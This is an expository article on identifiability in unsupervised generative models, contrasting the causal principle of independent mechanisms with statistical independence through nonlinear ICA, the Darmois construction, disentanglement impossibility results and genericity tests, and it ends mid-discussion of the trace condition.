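# Independence of mechanisms and statistical independence in unsupervised generative models

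## Generative models, causal structure and the meaning of independent mechanisms

A generative model turns random numbers into data, such as images or sound recordings, whose distribution matches that of a real collection. Two models can match the collection equally well and still describe different ways in which the data might have arisen. To choose between such models, some researchers use independence of mechanisms, a principle from the study of causality. It holds that the parts of a true causal process don't influence one another and that knowing one part gives no information about the others, so a suspiciously exact match between the parts of a model counts as evidence against it. Statistical independence, by contrast, is a relation between random variables. Two variables are statistically independent when their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions.

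### Latent factors and the functions that mix them

A latent-variable model generates data X from unobserved variables Z, the latent factors, through a mixing function f, so that X = f(Z). The standard example is a party where two people talk at once while two microphones record. The voices are the latent factors (called sources in engineering work on recovering them), the recordings are the data, and the mixing function represents the room's acoustics and the microphones' positions. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) use this as their motivating example in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*.

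Suppose two microphones record two voices, Z1 and Z2, and each picks up the nearer voice at full strength and the other at half strength. The recordings are then X1 = Z1 + ½Z2 and X2 = ½Z1 + Z2. In terms of the sum U1 = Z1 + Z2 and the difference U2 = Z1 − Z2, the same recordings are X1 = ¾U1 + ¼U2 and X2 = ¾U1 − ¼U2. This second model reproduces the recordings exactly, but each of its latent factors mixes the two voices. If nothing restricts the latent factors, further recordings cannot distinguish the two models. Requiring the factors to be statistically independent would rule out the sum and the difference, unless both voices were Gaussian with equal variance. With nonlinear mixing functions, however, independence is no longer enough to identify the voices.

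The trick works for any generator. If ω is an invertible transformation of the latent space, we can replace Z with ω⁻¹(Z) and f with f∘ω, and the output is still f(Z). *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) treats such maps as indeterminacy transformations, which change the generator but not the data distribution. Current systems use deep neural networks as mixing functions, and for these the set of such transformations is very large. According to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), the indeterminacy transformations of a general deep model with continuous latent factors are the diffeomorphisms of its latent space, that is, all smooth invertible maps with smooth inverses.

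### What a causal reading adds to a good fit

If two models fit the data perfectly, either can produce more recordings of the same party. It matters which one is right when we want to predict what would happen under changed conditions, because that requires a causal model.

A structural causal model assigns a value to each variable X_i by a rule of the form X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i). PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i, its "parents" in a graph of arrows without loops, and U_i is an unexplained noise term, independent of all the other noise terms. The symbol := means that the right-hand side determines the left, and not the other way round. An intervention replaces one of these rules and leaves the rest alone. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, while a soft one alters the function or the noise. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues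 (2021) explain that a statistical model specifies a single probability distribution, whereas a causal model specifies a set of them, one for each possible intervention. Their example is the number of storks in a region, which predicts the human birth rate quite well. The same joint distribution could arise if storks brought babies, if babies attracted storks, or if economic development drove both, but importing storks would change the birth rate only in the first case.

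The two models of the party disagree in the same way. Setting Z2 to zero in the first model silences the second speaker, and the microphones pick up the first voice at full and at half strength. Setting U2 to zero in the second model produces identical signals at both microphones, as if the two guests were speaking the same words in unison, which doesn't match the effect of silencing one guest. Someone who reads a generator causally therefore claims more than that its output looks right. They also claim that its internal steps correspond to steps in the world, and that changing one of them has the same effect as the corresponding change in the world.

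Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020) did this with a network that generates faces in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*. They located the channels in its last hidden layer that govern hair and reversed the sign of the corresponding weights. The resulting faces had fluorescent pink hair, a colour very rare or absent in the training photographs, but the haircuts kept their shape, which earlier layers control. Ordinary data analysis often relies on a similar expectation without stating it. As Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues (2017) point out in *Group invariance principles for causal generative models*, scientists who sort measurements into clusters expect another laboratory with slightly different conditions to find similar ones. A good fit to the first laboratory's data does not guarantee this.

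### Identifiability when only the data are observed

Identifiability is the property that makes such promises possible. Think of a model as a pair, a mixing function f and a distribution p for the latent factors, and write f∗p for the distribution of the data that results from drawing Z from p and applying f. Gresele and colleagues define a class of models as identifiable up to an equivalence relation ∼ if, for any two models in the class,

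f∗p = f′∗p′ implies (f, p) ∼ (f′, p′).

Two models in the class that produce the same data distribution can differ only in ways we have agreed in advance to ignore. If the class contains the true model, a model that perfectly fits unlimited data therefore matches the true one up to those differences.

Identifiability depends on which differences between models count as harmless. When the mixing is linear and invertible, and the latent factors are statistically independent with at most one Gaussian among them, the model is identifiable up to the order and scale of the factors. In the party example, these differences affect only how the recovered voices are numbered and how loud they are. For nonlinear mixing, Gresele and colleagues must also allow an invertible transformation of each factor separately, since this keeps independent factors independent. They do not allow a factor that blends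 two voices, and a model with such factors is a spurious solution even if it fits the data distribution exactly. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), which studies nonlinear models of this family, warns that identifiability is useful only if the equivalence class is narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions. A sufficiently broad relation ∼ would make every model identifiable, so identifiability would be uninformative.

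Many of the positive results for nonlinear mixing rely on an auxiliary variable. This is an extra quantity, usually observed, such as a time stamp, a class label or the index of an experimental environment, given which the latent factors are independent of one another. In recordings from many parties, for example, the label of the party could be the auxiliary variable if each speaker's typical loudness varied from party to party. "Unsupervised, with no auxiliary variable" describes the harder case, where a researcher has only samples of X. As *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) observes, an auxiliary variable may not exist, or the factors may not be independent given it. The remaining option is to restrict the mixing function. This requires a reason to think some mixing functions more credible than others, which independence of mechanisms is meant to provide.

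### The principle and its two halves

Schölkopf and colleagues state the principle that the causal process generating any system of variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". A module, or mechanism, is the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. With only two variables, the principle means that the distribution of the cause, P(cause), and the mechanism that produces the effect, P(effect | cause), contain no information about each other.

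Their worked example uses weather stations, each with an altitude and an average yearly temperature. Austrian and Swiss stations have different altitude distributions, so their joint distributions differ too. But the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both countries, so P(temperature | altitude) should stay almost unchanged. If we instead factor the joint distribution into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), both factors differ between the countries.

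The two verbs in the definition set different requirements. Mechanisms do not influence each other if altering one leaves the others unchanged, and they do not inform each other if knowing one does not help describe another. Mechanisms can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, two machines built from the same blueprint do not influence each other, since breaking one does not stop the other, but a full description of the first is nearly a description of the second.

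The requirement about influence is the older of the two and comes largely from economics. Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one structural equation leaves the others unchanged, and the historian of economics Kevin Hoover credits Herbert Simon with the criterion that the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. Judea Pearl later made the autonomy of mechanisms central to the modern theory of causality. The requirement about information is related to the generic viewpoint assumption in vision research, under which an observer should not explain a scene by supposing that objects happen to line up exactly with the line of sight.

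Neither requirement implies that the variables are statistically independent. Altitude and temperature are strongly dependent, which is compatible with the principle. In a larger causal graph, most variables may depend on each other even when all the mechanisms are independent. Statistical independence also doesn't apply directly to the mechanisms themselves. Each mechanism is a fixed function or distribution, so asking whether two of them are correlated makes no sense until we specify what varies.

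### Shared information as saved description length

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, a paper that reached its journal version in 2010, found a way to speak of information between fixed objects. They used Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(s) of a string of bits s is the length of the shortest program that prints s and stops. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

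I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. It counts the bits one saves by compressing x and y together instead of separately. Length and resemblance alone do not make it large. If two people each write down the same thousand binary digits, that looks like copying, until someone notices that the digits are those of π. A very short program prints them, so the two strings have little information to share, and coincidence becomes a fair explanation.

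Janzing and Schölkopf apply this to a cause X and an effect Y by imagining a source that emits values of X and a machine that turns each one into a value of Y. P(X) describes how the source is built, and P(Y | X) describes how the machine is built. If the two descriptions share much information, passing values from the source to the machine cannot explain it, so the designs must be linked in some other way, such as by a shared engineer. Janzing and Schölkopf prefer causal hypotheses that need no such link, meaning those for which I(P(X) : P(Y | X)) is close to zero.

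One of their examples shows the asymmetry between cause and effect at work. A switch X takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and it shifts a measurement Y, which is Gaussian with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. In the direction from X to Y there is nothing to share, because P(X) is a fair coin. In the opposite direction P(Y) is a curve with two humps (provided the shift is large enough), and describing it takes μ, λ and σ. The supposed mechanism is the S-shaped curve

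P(X = 1 | y) = ½(1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)),

and describing that takes μ and λ/σ². The same numbers turn up twice. Anyone who wanted to maintain that Y causes X would have to explain why the machine's curve sits exactly between the humps of the source, with exactly the matching slope. Choose the slope and position of the curve separately, and the joint distribution no longer consists of two Gaussians.

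For more than two variables, the shortest description of the joint distribution should be as long as the shortest descriptions of all the mechanisms combined. Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx had proposed this condition earlier, and Lemeire and Janzing (2013), in *Replacing Causal Faithfulness with Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, compared it with faithfulness, the more common assumption that the data show only the conditional independences implied by the causal graph. Both assumptions are meant to exclude coincidences, but faithfulness sometimes rules out a model because one mechanism is simple, for example deterministic, while algorithmic independence rules out a model only if different mechanisms share information. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) gives a recent version for single observations, in which a variable's value, given its direct causes and its mechanism,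 cannot be compressed further using the other mechanisms or the variables earlier in the causal order.

The algorithmic independence criterion detects matches only between complicated quantities, so it misses some coincidences. In *Conditional Independencies under the Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, Lemeire (2016) considers a Gaussian variable Y with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a variable X that equals 1 when Y exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If X is treated as the cause, the threshold that appears in P(Y | X) determines P(X = 0), and this kind of match should arouse suspicion. But when the threshold is zero, P(X = 0) is one half, a number too simple to contain any shared information, so the criterion does not detect the match.

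The principle also remains a postulate. Janzing and Schölkopf concede that deriving it from their general rule about causes and shared information would be circular, so they adopt it as a first principle. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* (Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf, 2015) offers some support from physics. It postulates that a system's initial state and the law that governs the system share no algorithmic information, provided that the state was prepared without knowledge of the law. It follows that the complexity of the state never decreases in a closed system with reversible dynamics, which resembles the second law of thermodynamics. Gas in the corner of a box, for example, spreads out, and only a specially tuned starting state would send it back. The proviso matters because the principle is a poor guide when the mechanism depends on the cause, as when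 a sound engineer places microphones to suit particular speakers.

Nobody can apply the algorithmic version directly, because no program computes K(s) for every string. The true distribution is also never fully known from data, an objection that *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) discusses. The probability that a real coin lands heads might even be an uncomputable number, in which case its complexity is infinite. For two particular objects, "close to zero" has no agreed cutoff, just as a statistical test has no natural significance level. And in a stationary time series the same mechanism acts at every step, so the mechanisms at different steps are not independent at all, even when the causal order is correct. Lemeire and Janzing accept that the condition is not directly usable and defend it as the inspiration for methods that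 are. Each of those methods replaces Kolmogorov complexity with something computable, and which models pass depends more on that replacement than on the principle.

### Random rotations and local changes of volume

Janzing and Schölkopf themselves suggested one substitute, which is to measure how far an object is from being symmetric under some set of transformations. The set has to be a group, which means that applying two of its transformations in succession gives another one in the set, doing nothing counts as a transformation in the set, and every transformation has an inverse in the set. A group must also satisfy the associative law, which always holds for successive transformations. For example, the rotations of the plane about a fixed point form a group. A turn of 30 degrees followed by one of 40 is a turn of 70, and a turn of −30 degrees undoes a turn of 30.

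A group's action on a space is the way it moves the points of that space. Rotation by an angle θ acts on the plane by sending (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). Applying one rotation and then another must give the same result as applying their combination once. The same group can also act on other objects, such as whole images or probability distributions over the plane.

The Haar measure is the distribution for choosing a transformation "at random" without favouring any of them. For rotations, this means drawing the angle uniformly between 0 and 360 degrees. Adding a fixed angle, such as 30 degrees, to every draw leaves the distribution unchanged, and this invariance defines the measure. Compact groups, which are loosely speaking bounded, have exactly one Haar measure with total probability one. The group of shifts along an infinite line is not compact and has no uniform probability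 distribution.

Averaging a quantity over random rotations gives a baseline for judging whether a particular value is typical. For example, the square of the horizontal coordinate of the point (5, 0) is 25. The average of that square over all rotations of the point about the origin is 12.5, half the squared distance from the origin. The original value is twice the average and the largest that any rotation can produce, a sign that the point lies in a special direction relative to the horizontal axis. Besserve and colleagues (2017) turn this sort of comparison into a general test for the relation between a cause and its mechanism.

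A second family of criteria concerns the mixing function f itself, through its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives with one column for each latent factor. The column for factor i shows in which direction and how fast the data move when only that factor changes slightly. For example, a lamp on an arm that swivels and extends has position (r cos φ, r sin φ), where r is the arm's length and φ is its angle. The latent factors are r and φ, and the lamp's position is the data. Lengthening the arm moves the lamp outwards, so the first column is (cos φ, sin φ). Swivelling the arm moves the lamp sideways, faster when the arm is longer, so the second column is (−r sin φ, r cos φ).

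The absolute value of the Jacobian determinant is the factor by which f scales the area or volume of a tiny region around a point. For the lamp, it equals the arm length r. A small rectangle of settings covers twice as much area at arm length 2 as at arm length 1, so if all settings in some range are equally likely, the lamp's positions are half as dense at arm length 2. In general, if f is smooth and invertible, the density of the data at f(z) is the density of the latent factors at z divided by this absolute value. The determinant does not determine how the columns lie relative to one another, since a long thin parallelogram and a square can have the same area. Gresele and colleagues therefore look at the separate columns, which in the party example correspond to how each speaker's position influences the recording.

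## The case for statistical independence, and where it fails

The usual way to recover latent factors requires only that the recovered factors be statistically independent, and places no condition on the columns of the Jacobian. This is enough when the mixing is linear. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, described the method as a search for the linear transformation of the data that makes the outputs as independent as possible. Principal component analysis, which it extends, only removes correlations.

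The assumption often has a physical justification. Two guests who are talking to different people about different things produce nearly independent voices, whatever the room does to the sound. The assumption is also easier to test than independence of mechanisms. With enough samples, we can test whether the recovered factors are statistically independent, but we cannot compute how much information two mechanisms share.

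### Recovering linearly mixed factors

In the linear model X = AZ, A is an invertible n × n matrix and the n latent factors in Z are independent and not constant. If at most one factor is Gaussian, any invertible linear transformation of X with independent outputs recovers the factors up to order and scale (including sign). This result requires no further knowledge of the factors' distributions.

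According to *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022), the result follows from a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published in 1953. Two weighted sums of the same independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, complain that engineers rely on the theorem but pay little attention to its derivation. Each recovered output is a weighted sum of the true factors. A non-Gaussian factor cannot appear in two outputs, because the outputs would then be dependent. A single Gaussian factor cannot either, because it would be the only factor the two outputs shared and would make them correlated. So each factor appears in only one output, and since there are as many outputs as factors, each output contains only one factor.

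Some of this still holds under measurement noise. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, considers factors that cannot be split into a Gaussian part and an independent remainder. If the mixing matrix A has linearly independent columns, A and the factors' distributions remain identifiable up to order, scale and a constant shift, even when the recordings contain Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlations.

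Statistical independence can even reveal which of two variables causes the other. Suppose X1 = E1 and X2 = bX1 + E2, where b is not zero and the disturbances E1 and E2 are independent and non-Gaussian. X1 and X2 are linear mixtures of the disturbances, so independent component analysis recovers E1 and E2. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, show how the causal direction follows. The cause must be the variable that equals a disturbance by itself, which here is X1, since E1 = X1 while E2 = X2 − bX1 involves both variables. With Gaussian disturbances, "X1 causes X2" and "X2 causes X1" fit equally well.

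### Why Gaussian factors are the exception

Let Z1 and Z2 be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Its contour lines are circles, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

V1 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2 and V2 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2,

and these are again independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. If we undo the rotation in the first step of the mixing, V1 and V2 produce exactly the same recordings as Z1 and Z2. More data would not help, because a Gaussian distribution has no features beyond its means and covariances. Two recordings supply two variances and one covariance, and three numbers cannot determine the four entries of a mixing matrix.

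If Z1 and Z2 are instead uniform between −1 and 1, their joint distribution fills a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. When V2 is close to its maximum of √2, both Z1 and Z2 must be close to 1, so V1 must be close to 0. When V2 is 0, V1 can lie anywhere between −√2 and √2. The rotated variables are uncorrelated but dependent, so a search for independent outputs rejects them.

Excess kurtosis, which is based on fourth powers, measures the difference. Forré lists it as 0 for a Gaussian variable and −6/5 for a uniform one. If we rescale the factors to variance 1 and take a combination w1Z1 + w2Z2 with w1² + w2² = 1, its excess kurtosis is w1⁴ times that of Z1 plus w2⁴ times that of Z2. At 45 degrees, w1⁴ and w2⁴ are both ¼, so two uniform factors give −3/5, halfway between the uniform and Gaussian values. We can therefore find the original voices by looking for the combinations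 whose excess kurtosis is farthest from zero. Every combination of Gaussian factors has an excess kurtosis of zero. The same is true of some non-Gaussian factors, but the identifiability theorem still covers those because it doesn't depend on kurtosis.

### The Darmois construction

Independence is far too easy to achieve once nonlinear transformations are allowed. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti credit Darmois with a construction from 1952 that makes any data independent. It uses the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a variable X is at most x. Applying this function to X replaces every value with its percentile. The result is uniform between 0 and 1 for any distribution with a density.

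For two recordings, the construction computes

Y1 = P(X1 ≤ x1) and Y2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1).

Y1 is the percentile of the first recording, so it is uniform. To find Y2, we look only at the cases in which the first recording has the value x1, and take the percentile of x2 among them. Y2 is uniform within that group whatever the value of x1, so it is independent of the first recording and therefore of Y1. With a third recording, we would take its percentile among the cases that agree on the first two, and so on.

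Nothing in this recipe refers to how the data arose. Gresele and colleagues point out that its outputs are independent even if the true latent factors are not.

The party example shows what goes wrong. The microphones again record X1 = Z1 + ½Z2 and X2 = ½Z1 + Z2, and each voice is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the voices are at 0.4 and 0.6 at some moment, so the recordings are 0.7 and 0.8. For x1 between ½ and 1, P(X1 ≤ x1) is x1 − ¼, which gives Y1 = 0.45. When X1 = 0.7, the first voice is uniform between 0.2 and 0.7 and X2 = 1.4 − 1.5Z1, so the second recording is uniform between 0.35 and 1.1. Since 0.8 is 60 per cent of the way up that range, Y2 = 0.6. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

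| Voices (Z1, Z2) | Recordings (X1, X2) | Darmois outputs (Y1, Y2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.45 | 0.09, 0.67 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.16, 0.50 |

Between the first two rows, the first voice rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but Y1 stays at 0.45. Between the last two rows, the second voice stays at 0.4, but Y2 falls from 0.67 to 0.50. The outputs are perfectly independent, but neither is a voice, so this solution is spurious. Linear independent component analysis would have separated these voices, since they are uniform and the mixing is linear. The spurious solution is possible because nonlinear transformations are allowed.

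Y1 is just the first recording on a different scale. If we had started with the second microphone, its recording would have counted as an independent factor instead. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call this consequence absurd. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because transforming each output separately can give it any distribution, so even a researcher who knew the exact distribution of each voice could not reject the Darmois solution.

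### Rotating any factors through a Gaussian

Another construction starts from a solution that already fits the data. A measure-preserving automorphism is an invertible map from the latent space to itself that moves the individual points but leaves their distribution unchanged. For Gaussian factors with equal variance, every rotation about the mean is one. For other independent factors, Gresele and colleagues use the map

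a = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F,

which we read from right to left. F replaces each factor with its percentile, and Φ⁻¹ replaces each percentile with the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian variable. R rotates the resulting Gaussian pair, which leaves its distribution as it was. Then Φ turns the rotated values back into percentiles, and F⁻¹ restores the original distributions.

The two uniform voices can again be rotated by 45 degrees, this time after converting them to Gaussian values. Voices at 0.9 and 0.5 have Gaussian values of about 1.28 and 0. The rotation moves these to 0.91 and 0.91, which are both at the 82nd percentile, so the new factors are 0.82 and 0.82. If the first voice drops to 0.5 while the second stays at 0.5, both Gaussian values are 0 and the new factors are 0.5 and 0.5, so changing one voice has changed both factors. Over the whole recording, however, the new factors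 are uniform and independent, like the voices. Rotating the uniform values directly made them dependent, and converting them to Gaussian values first avoids this. Every angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees gives a spurious solution, so there are infinitely many.

If the mixing is unrestricted, no assumption about the joint distribution of the factors can identify them, even one that specifies how they depend on one another. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) show this in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. They take factors z with any joint distribution, apply a Darmois-type map g that makes them independent and Gaussian, rotate the result with a matrix M, and undo g. The new factors g⁻¹(Mg(z)) have the same joint distribution as z, so an assumption about that distribution can't distinguish between them.

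Khemakhem and colleagues also derive a formula that explains why independence cannot choose between models that fit equally well. For a noiseless model whose factor distributions match those of the recovered factors, the average log-likelihood of the data is

−(total correlation of the recovered factors) − (entropy of the data).

Total correlation measures how far variables are from independence, and it is zero only if they are independent. The entropy is the same for every model, so improving the fit is the same task as making the recovered factors more independent. (The original formula conditions on an auxiliary variable, but the calculation is the same without one.) All the models that fit perfectly have independent factors, so independence cannot distinguish between them.

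### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The best-known general result on nonlinear mixing is from a 1999 paper by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen. The 1998 conference version, *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, shows that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and constructs families of them. No method can therefore guarantee recovery of independent factors from independent samples of X under arbitrary smooth, invertible mixing. The two remaining options are to use temporal structure or to restrict the mixing function. On his *Publications* page, Hyvärinen describes the non-uniqueness as a problem for data without temporal structure, and adds that the 1999 paper also proposes an identifiable version with a strongly restricted nonlinearity.

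In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem about disentanglement. They call a representation disentangled if changing one true factor changes only one of its coordinates. The theorem is that, for any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the distribution and make every new factor depend on every old one almost everywhere. The proof uses the detour through the Gaussian, but replaces R with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.

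Suppose a method finds a representation that is disentangled with respect to the true factors. The theorem supplies a second generative model with the same data distribution, and the representation is entangled with respect to that model's factors. Because the method uses only the data, it cannot distinguish the two models and must fail for at least one of them. This rules out any guarantee of unsupervised disentanglement for arbitrary generative models with independent factors. The theorem does not cover dependent factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the journal version, still presents a similar result for them only as an expectation, although the argument of Khemakhem and colleagues already shows that such factors are not identifiable.

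The theorem establishes that successful disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data. It does not show that every method must fail on every data set. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concedes that the theorem ignores whatever structure real generative processes have, and that training might favour the disentangled solution over its entangled counterpart.

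Locatello and colleagues also looked for such success in practice, training more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets. They used six methods that encourage independent factors in different ways, with six strengths of encouragement for each method and 50 random seeds. The factors sampled during training were mostly uncorrelated, as the methods' designers intended, but the average values that researchers normally use as the representation often remained correlated. The random seed and the strength of encouragement mattered more for disentanglement than the choice of method. Encouraging independence did not consistently lead to the right factors, and without the true labels the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models. These results fit the theorem well, though they don't prove that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible on these images.

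### Conditioning on an auxiliary variable

Those who rely on statistical independence have a good reply, which is to demand it many times over. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner add an observed auxiliary variable u and assume that the factors are independent given each of its values:

log p(z | u) = q1(z1, u) + … + qn(zn, u).

Each function qi describes how the distribution of one factor varies with u. The variable u can be a time stamp, a class label, the past of a time series, or the text that accompanies an image. The factors of a spurious solution now have to be independent for every value of u.

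Suppose that both voices are Gaussian with mean 0. At the first party both have variance 1, and at the second the first speaker is louder, with variance 4. The rotated factors V1 and V2 have covariance (Var Z1 − Var Z2)/2, which is 0 at the first party and 1.5 at the second. Two parties are therefore enough in this case to show that the rotation is spurious. If only the mean of the first voice had changed, the covariance would have been 0 at both parties and the rotation would not have been detected.

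In general, u must change the distributions of the factors strongly and in sufficiently different ways. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner call this the assumption of variability. For each value of u, the first and second derivatives of every qi with respect to its factor form a list of 2n numbers. At every point in the latent space, there must be 2n + 1 values of u for which subtracting one value's list from each of the others gives 2n linearly independent differences. Two voices therefore require at least five suitably different parties. Under this assumption, the theorem identifies the factors up to the harmless ambiguities of nonlinear mixing, for any smooth invertible mixing function.

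To recover the factors in practice, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner train a neural network to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled values of u. If the network is invertible and flexible enough, and the data are unlimited, the features it computes from x are the latent factors, up to the same ambiguities.

Khemakhem and colleagues prove a similar result for variational autoencoders, a type of deep generative model. The result allows noise and fewer factors than observed variables. It assumes that each factor's distribution, given u, belongs to an exponential family with k parameters that vary with u. For example, a Gaussian with changing mean and variance has k = 2. At least nk + 1 values of u must produce sufficiently different parameters. If k is at least 2 and the mixing function is smooth, the factors are identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each.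 If the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, a rotation remains undetermined, as in the party example. The published paper also claimed a result for discrete data, but Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew it after finding an error in the proof.

They tested the method on five simulated factors in 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each, with the segment number as u. The recovered factors correlated with the true ones at more than 0.95 on average. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement, none of which used u, did not recover the factors. The simulated data satisfied the theory's assumptions by design, so the test confirms that the theory can work in practice but not that real data satisfy those assumptions.

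These theorems assume unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, calculates how many samples the approach needs, up to constant factors:

n ≈ (d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

In this formula, n is the number of samples, d the number of factors, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated probability of exceeding it. Δ measures how much the distributions of the factors differ between values of u. Doubling the number of factors requires about twice as much data, and halving the error requires four times as much. Jiang's simulations closely matched the predictions for d and Δ, but not the one for ε. Ten times as much data should have cut the error by about two thirds, but in the configuration that Jiang highlights as progress, the fitted trend implies a reduction of about 0.3 per cent. Jiang attributes the gap to the training procedure, which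 may stop far from the best network, and reports that the theory held under more favourable training conditions. For now, the formula is more reliable for estimating the error achievable with a given amount of data than the error ordinary training will reach.

### When only the data are available

All of this depends on u varying. If u is constant, the differences between the lists of derivatives are all zero, so the assumption of variability fails. In Jiang's formula Δ is then zero, so no amount of data is enough. Conditional independence reduces to ordinary independence, and the Darmois construction and the rotated Gaussian again produce spurious solutions.

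A researcher might try to create an auxiliary variable, for example by sorting the recordings into groups according to their values. This can violate the theorems' requirement that the true factors be independent within each group. Suppose we put all the recordings with X1 above 1 into one group. If the first voice is at 0.6, the second must be above 0.8 for the recording to qualify, but if the first voice is at 1, the second need only be above 0. The voices are therefore dependent within the group, even though they are independent overall. Someone who sees only X cannot check whether a grouping has this effect.

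Most of the results require observing u, though Gresele and colleagues mention one exception. Time order, where it exists, can also supply the missing constraints, because independent factors must be independent across time as well, so one voice now must be independent of the other a moment ago. Unrelated photographs have neither labels nor an order, which leaves only restrictions on the mixing function. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner surveyed these restrictions in 2019 and found very few results, most of them under very restrictive conditions. One example was a linear mixture followed by a separate distortion of each recording, which is plausible for cheap microphones but not for photographs.

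## Independence of cause and mechanism as invariance under random transformations

Restricting the mixing function requires a way to tell credible functions from contrived ones. The original measure, shared description length, is not computable, so Besserve and colleagues replace it with a test that can be run on a proposed model. They transform the cause at random, keep the mechanism fixed, and compare the new outputs with the original output.

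The opening example is a drawing that contains seven straight lines. It could show one object partly covering another, or two objects that don't overlap but whose outlines happen to fit together exactly. If the relative position of the objects changes at random, the drawing still contains seven lines in the first case. In the second case, edges that used to coincide become visible separately, and the count rises by at least two. So only the second explanation needs a coincidence to account for the seven lines.

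### The genericity equation

In the general version, x is the cause, or a property of the cause that we want to study, m is the mechanism, and mx is the effect. In the drawing, x is the arrangement of the objects, and m turns that arrangement into visible lines.

The generic group G is a compact group of transformations that act on the cause. It should turn a cause into other causes that we would have thought equally likely before seeing the effect. The contrast C is a real-valued function of the effect, such as the number of lines. The expected generic contrast is its average when we transform the cause at random before applying the mechanism:

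⟨C⟩ = E_g C(mgx), with g drawn from the Haar measure.

The genericity equation requires the actual contrast to be close to this average,

C(mx) ≈ E_g C(mgx),

and the generic ratio is the left-hand side divided by the right-hand side. For the drawing, the ratio is 1 if one object covers the other, and at most 7/9, or about 0.78, if the outlines fit together.

Why should a true causal model have a ratio near one? Suppose nature draws the cause from a prior distribution that the group leaves unchanged. We can then think of the draw as having two steps. Nature first picks a starting cause x̃ and then applies a random transformation g to it. Every cause that can result from the same x̃ has the same expected generic contrast, because a random transformation of gx̃ is also just a random transformation of x̃. The denominator of the ratio therefore depends only on x̃, and the numerator, averaged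 over g, equals that denominator:

E_x[C(mx) / ⟨C⟩] = E_x̃[E_g C(mgx̃) / ⟨C⟩] = 1.

This holds for any mechanism chosen without regard to the cause, as long as the expected contrast is not zero. It also holds if the cause is fixed and nature draws the mechanism from an invariant prior. Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues (2021) warn in *Cause-effect inference through spectral independence in linear dynamical systems* that without an invariant prior the average may differ from one, leaving little reason to expect a ratio near one in any particular case.

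Even with an invariant prior, an average ratio of one doesn't mean that individual ratios are close to one. For example, the ratio could be 0 half the time and 2 the other half. A ratio far from one is evidence against a model only if nearly all random transformations give ratios close to one. This property, known as concentration of measure, is common in high-dimensional spaces and absent in low-dimensional ones.

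### The trace condition

*Telling cause from effect based on high-dimensional observations* (Janzing, Hoyer and Schölkopf, 2009) had already proposed a test of this kind for linear mechanisms. Besserve and colleagues show that it tests for genericity under rotations. Suppose the cause X has n coordinates and the effect is Y = AX for some matrix A. The covariance matrix Σ of X has the variances of the coordinates on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The covariance matrix of Y is AΣAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged.

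A rotation U turns Σ into UΣUᵀ, so the cause varies as much as before but in different directions. We use the average variance of the effect's coordinates as the contrast. This is τ(AΣAᵀ), where τ, the normalised trace, averages the diagonal entries of a matrix.

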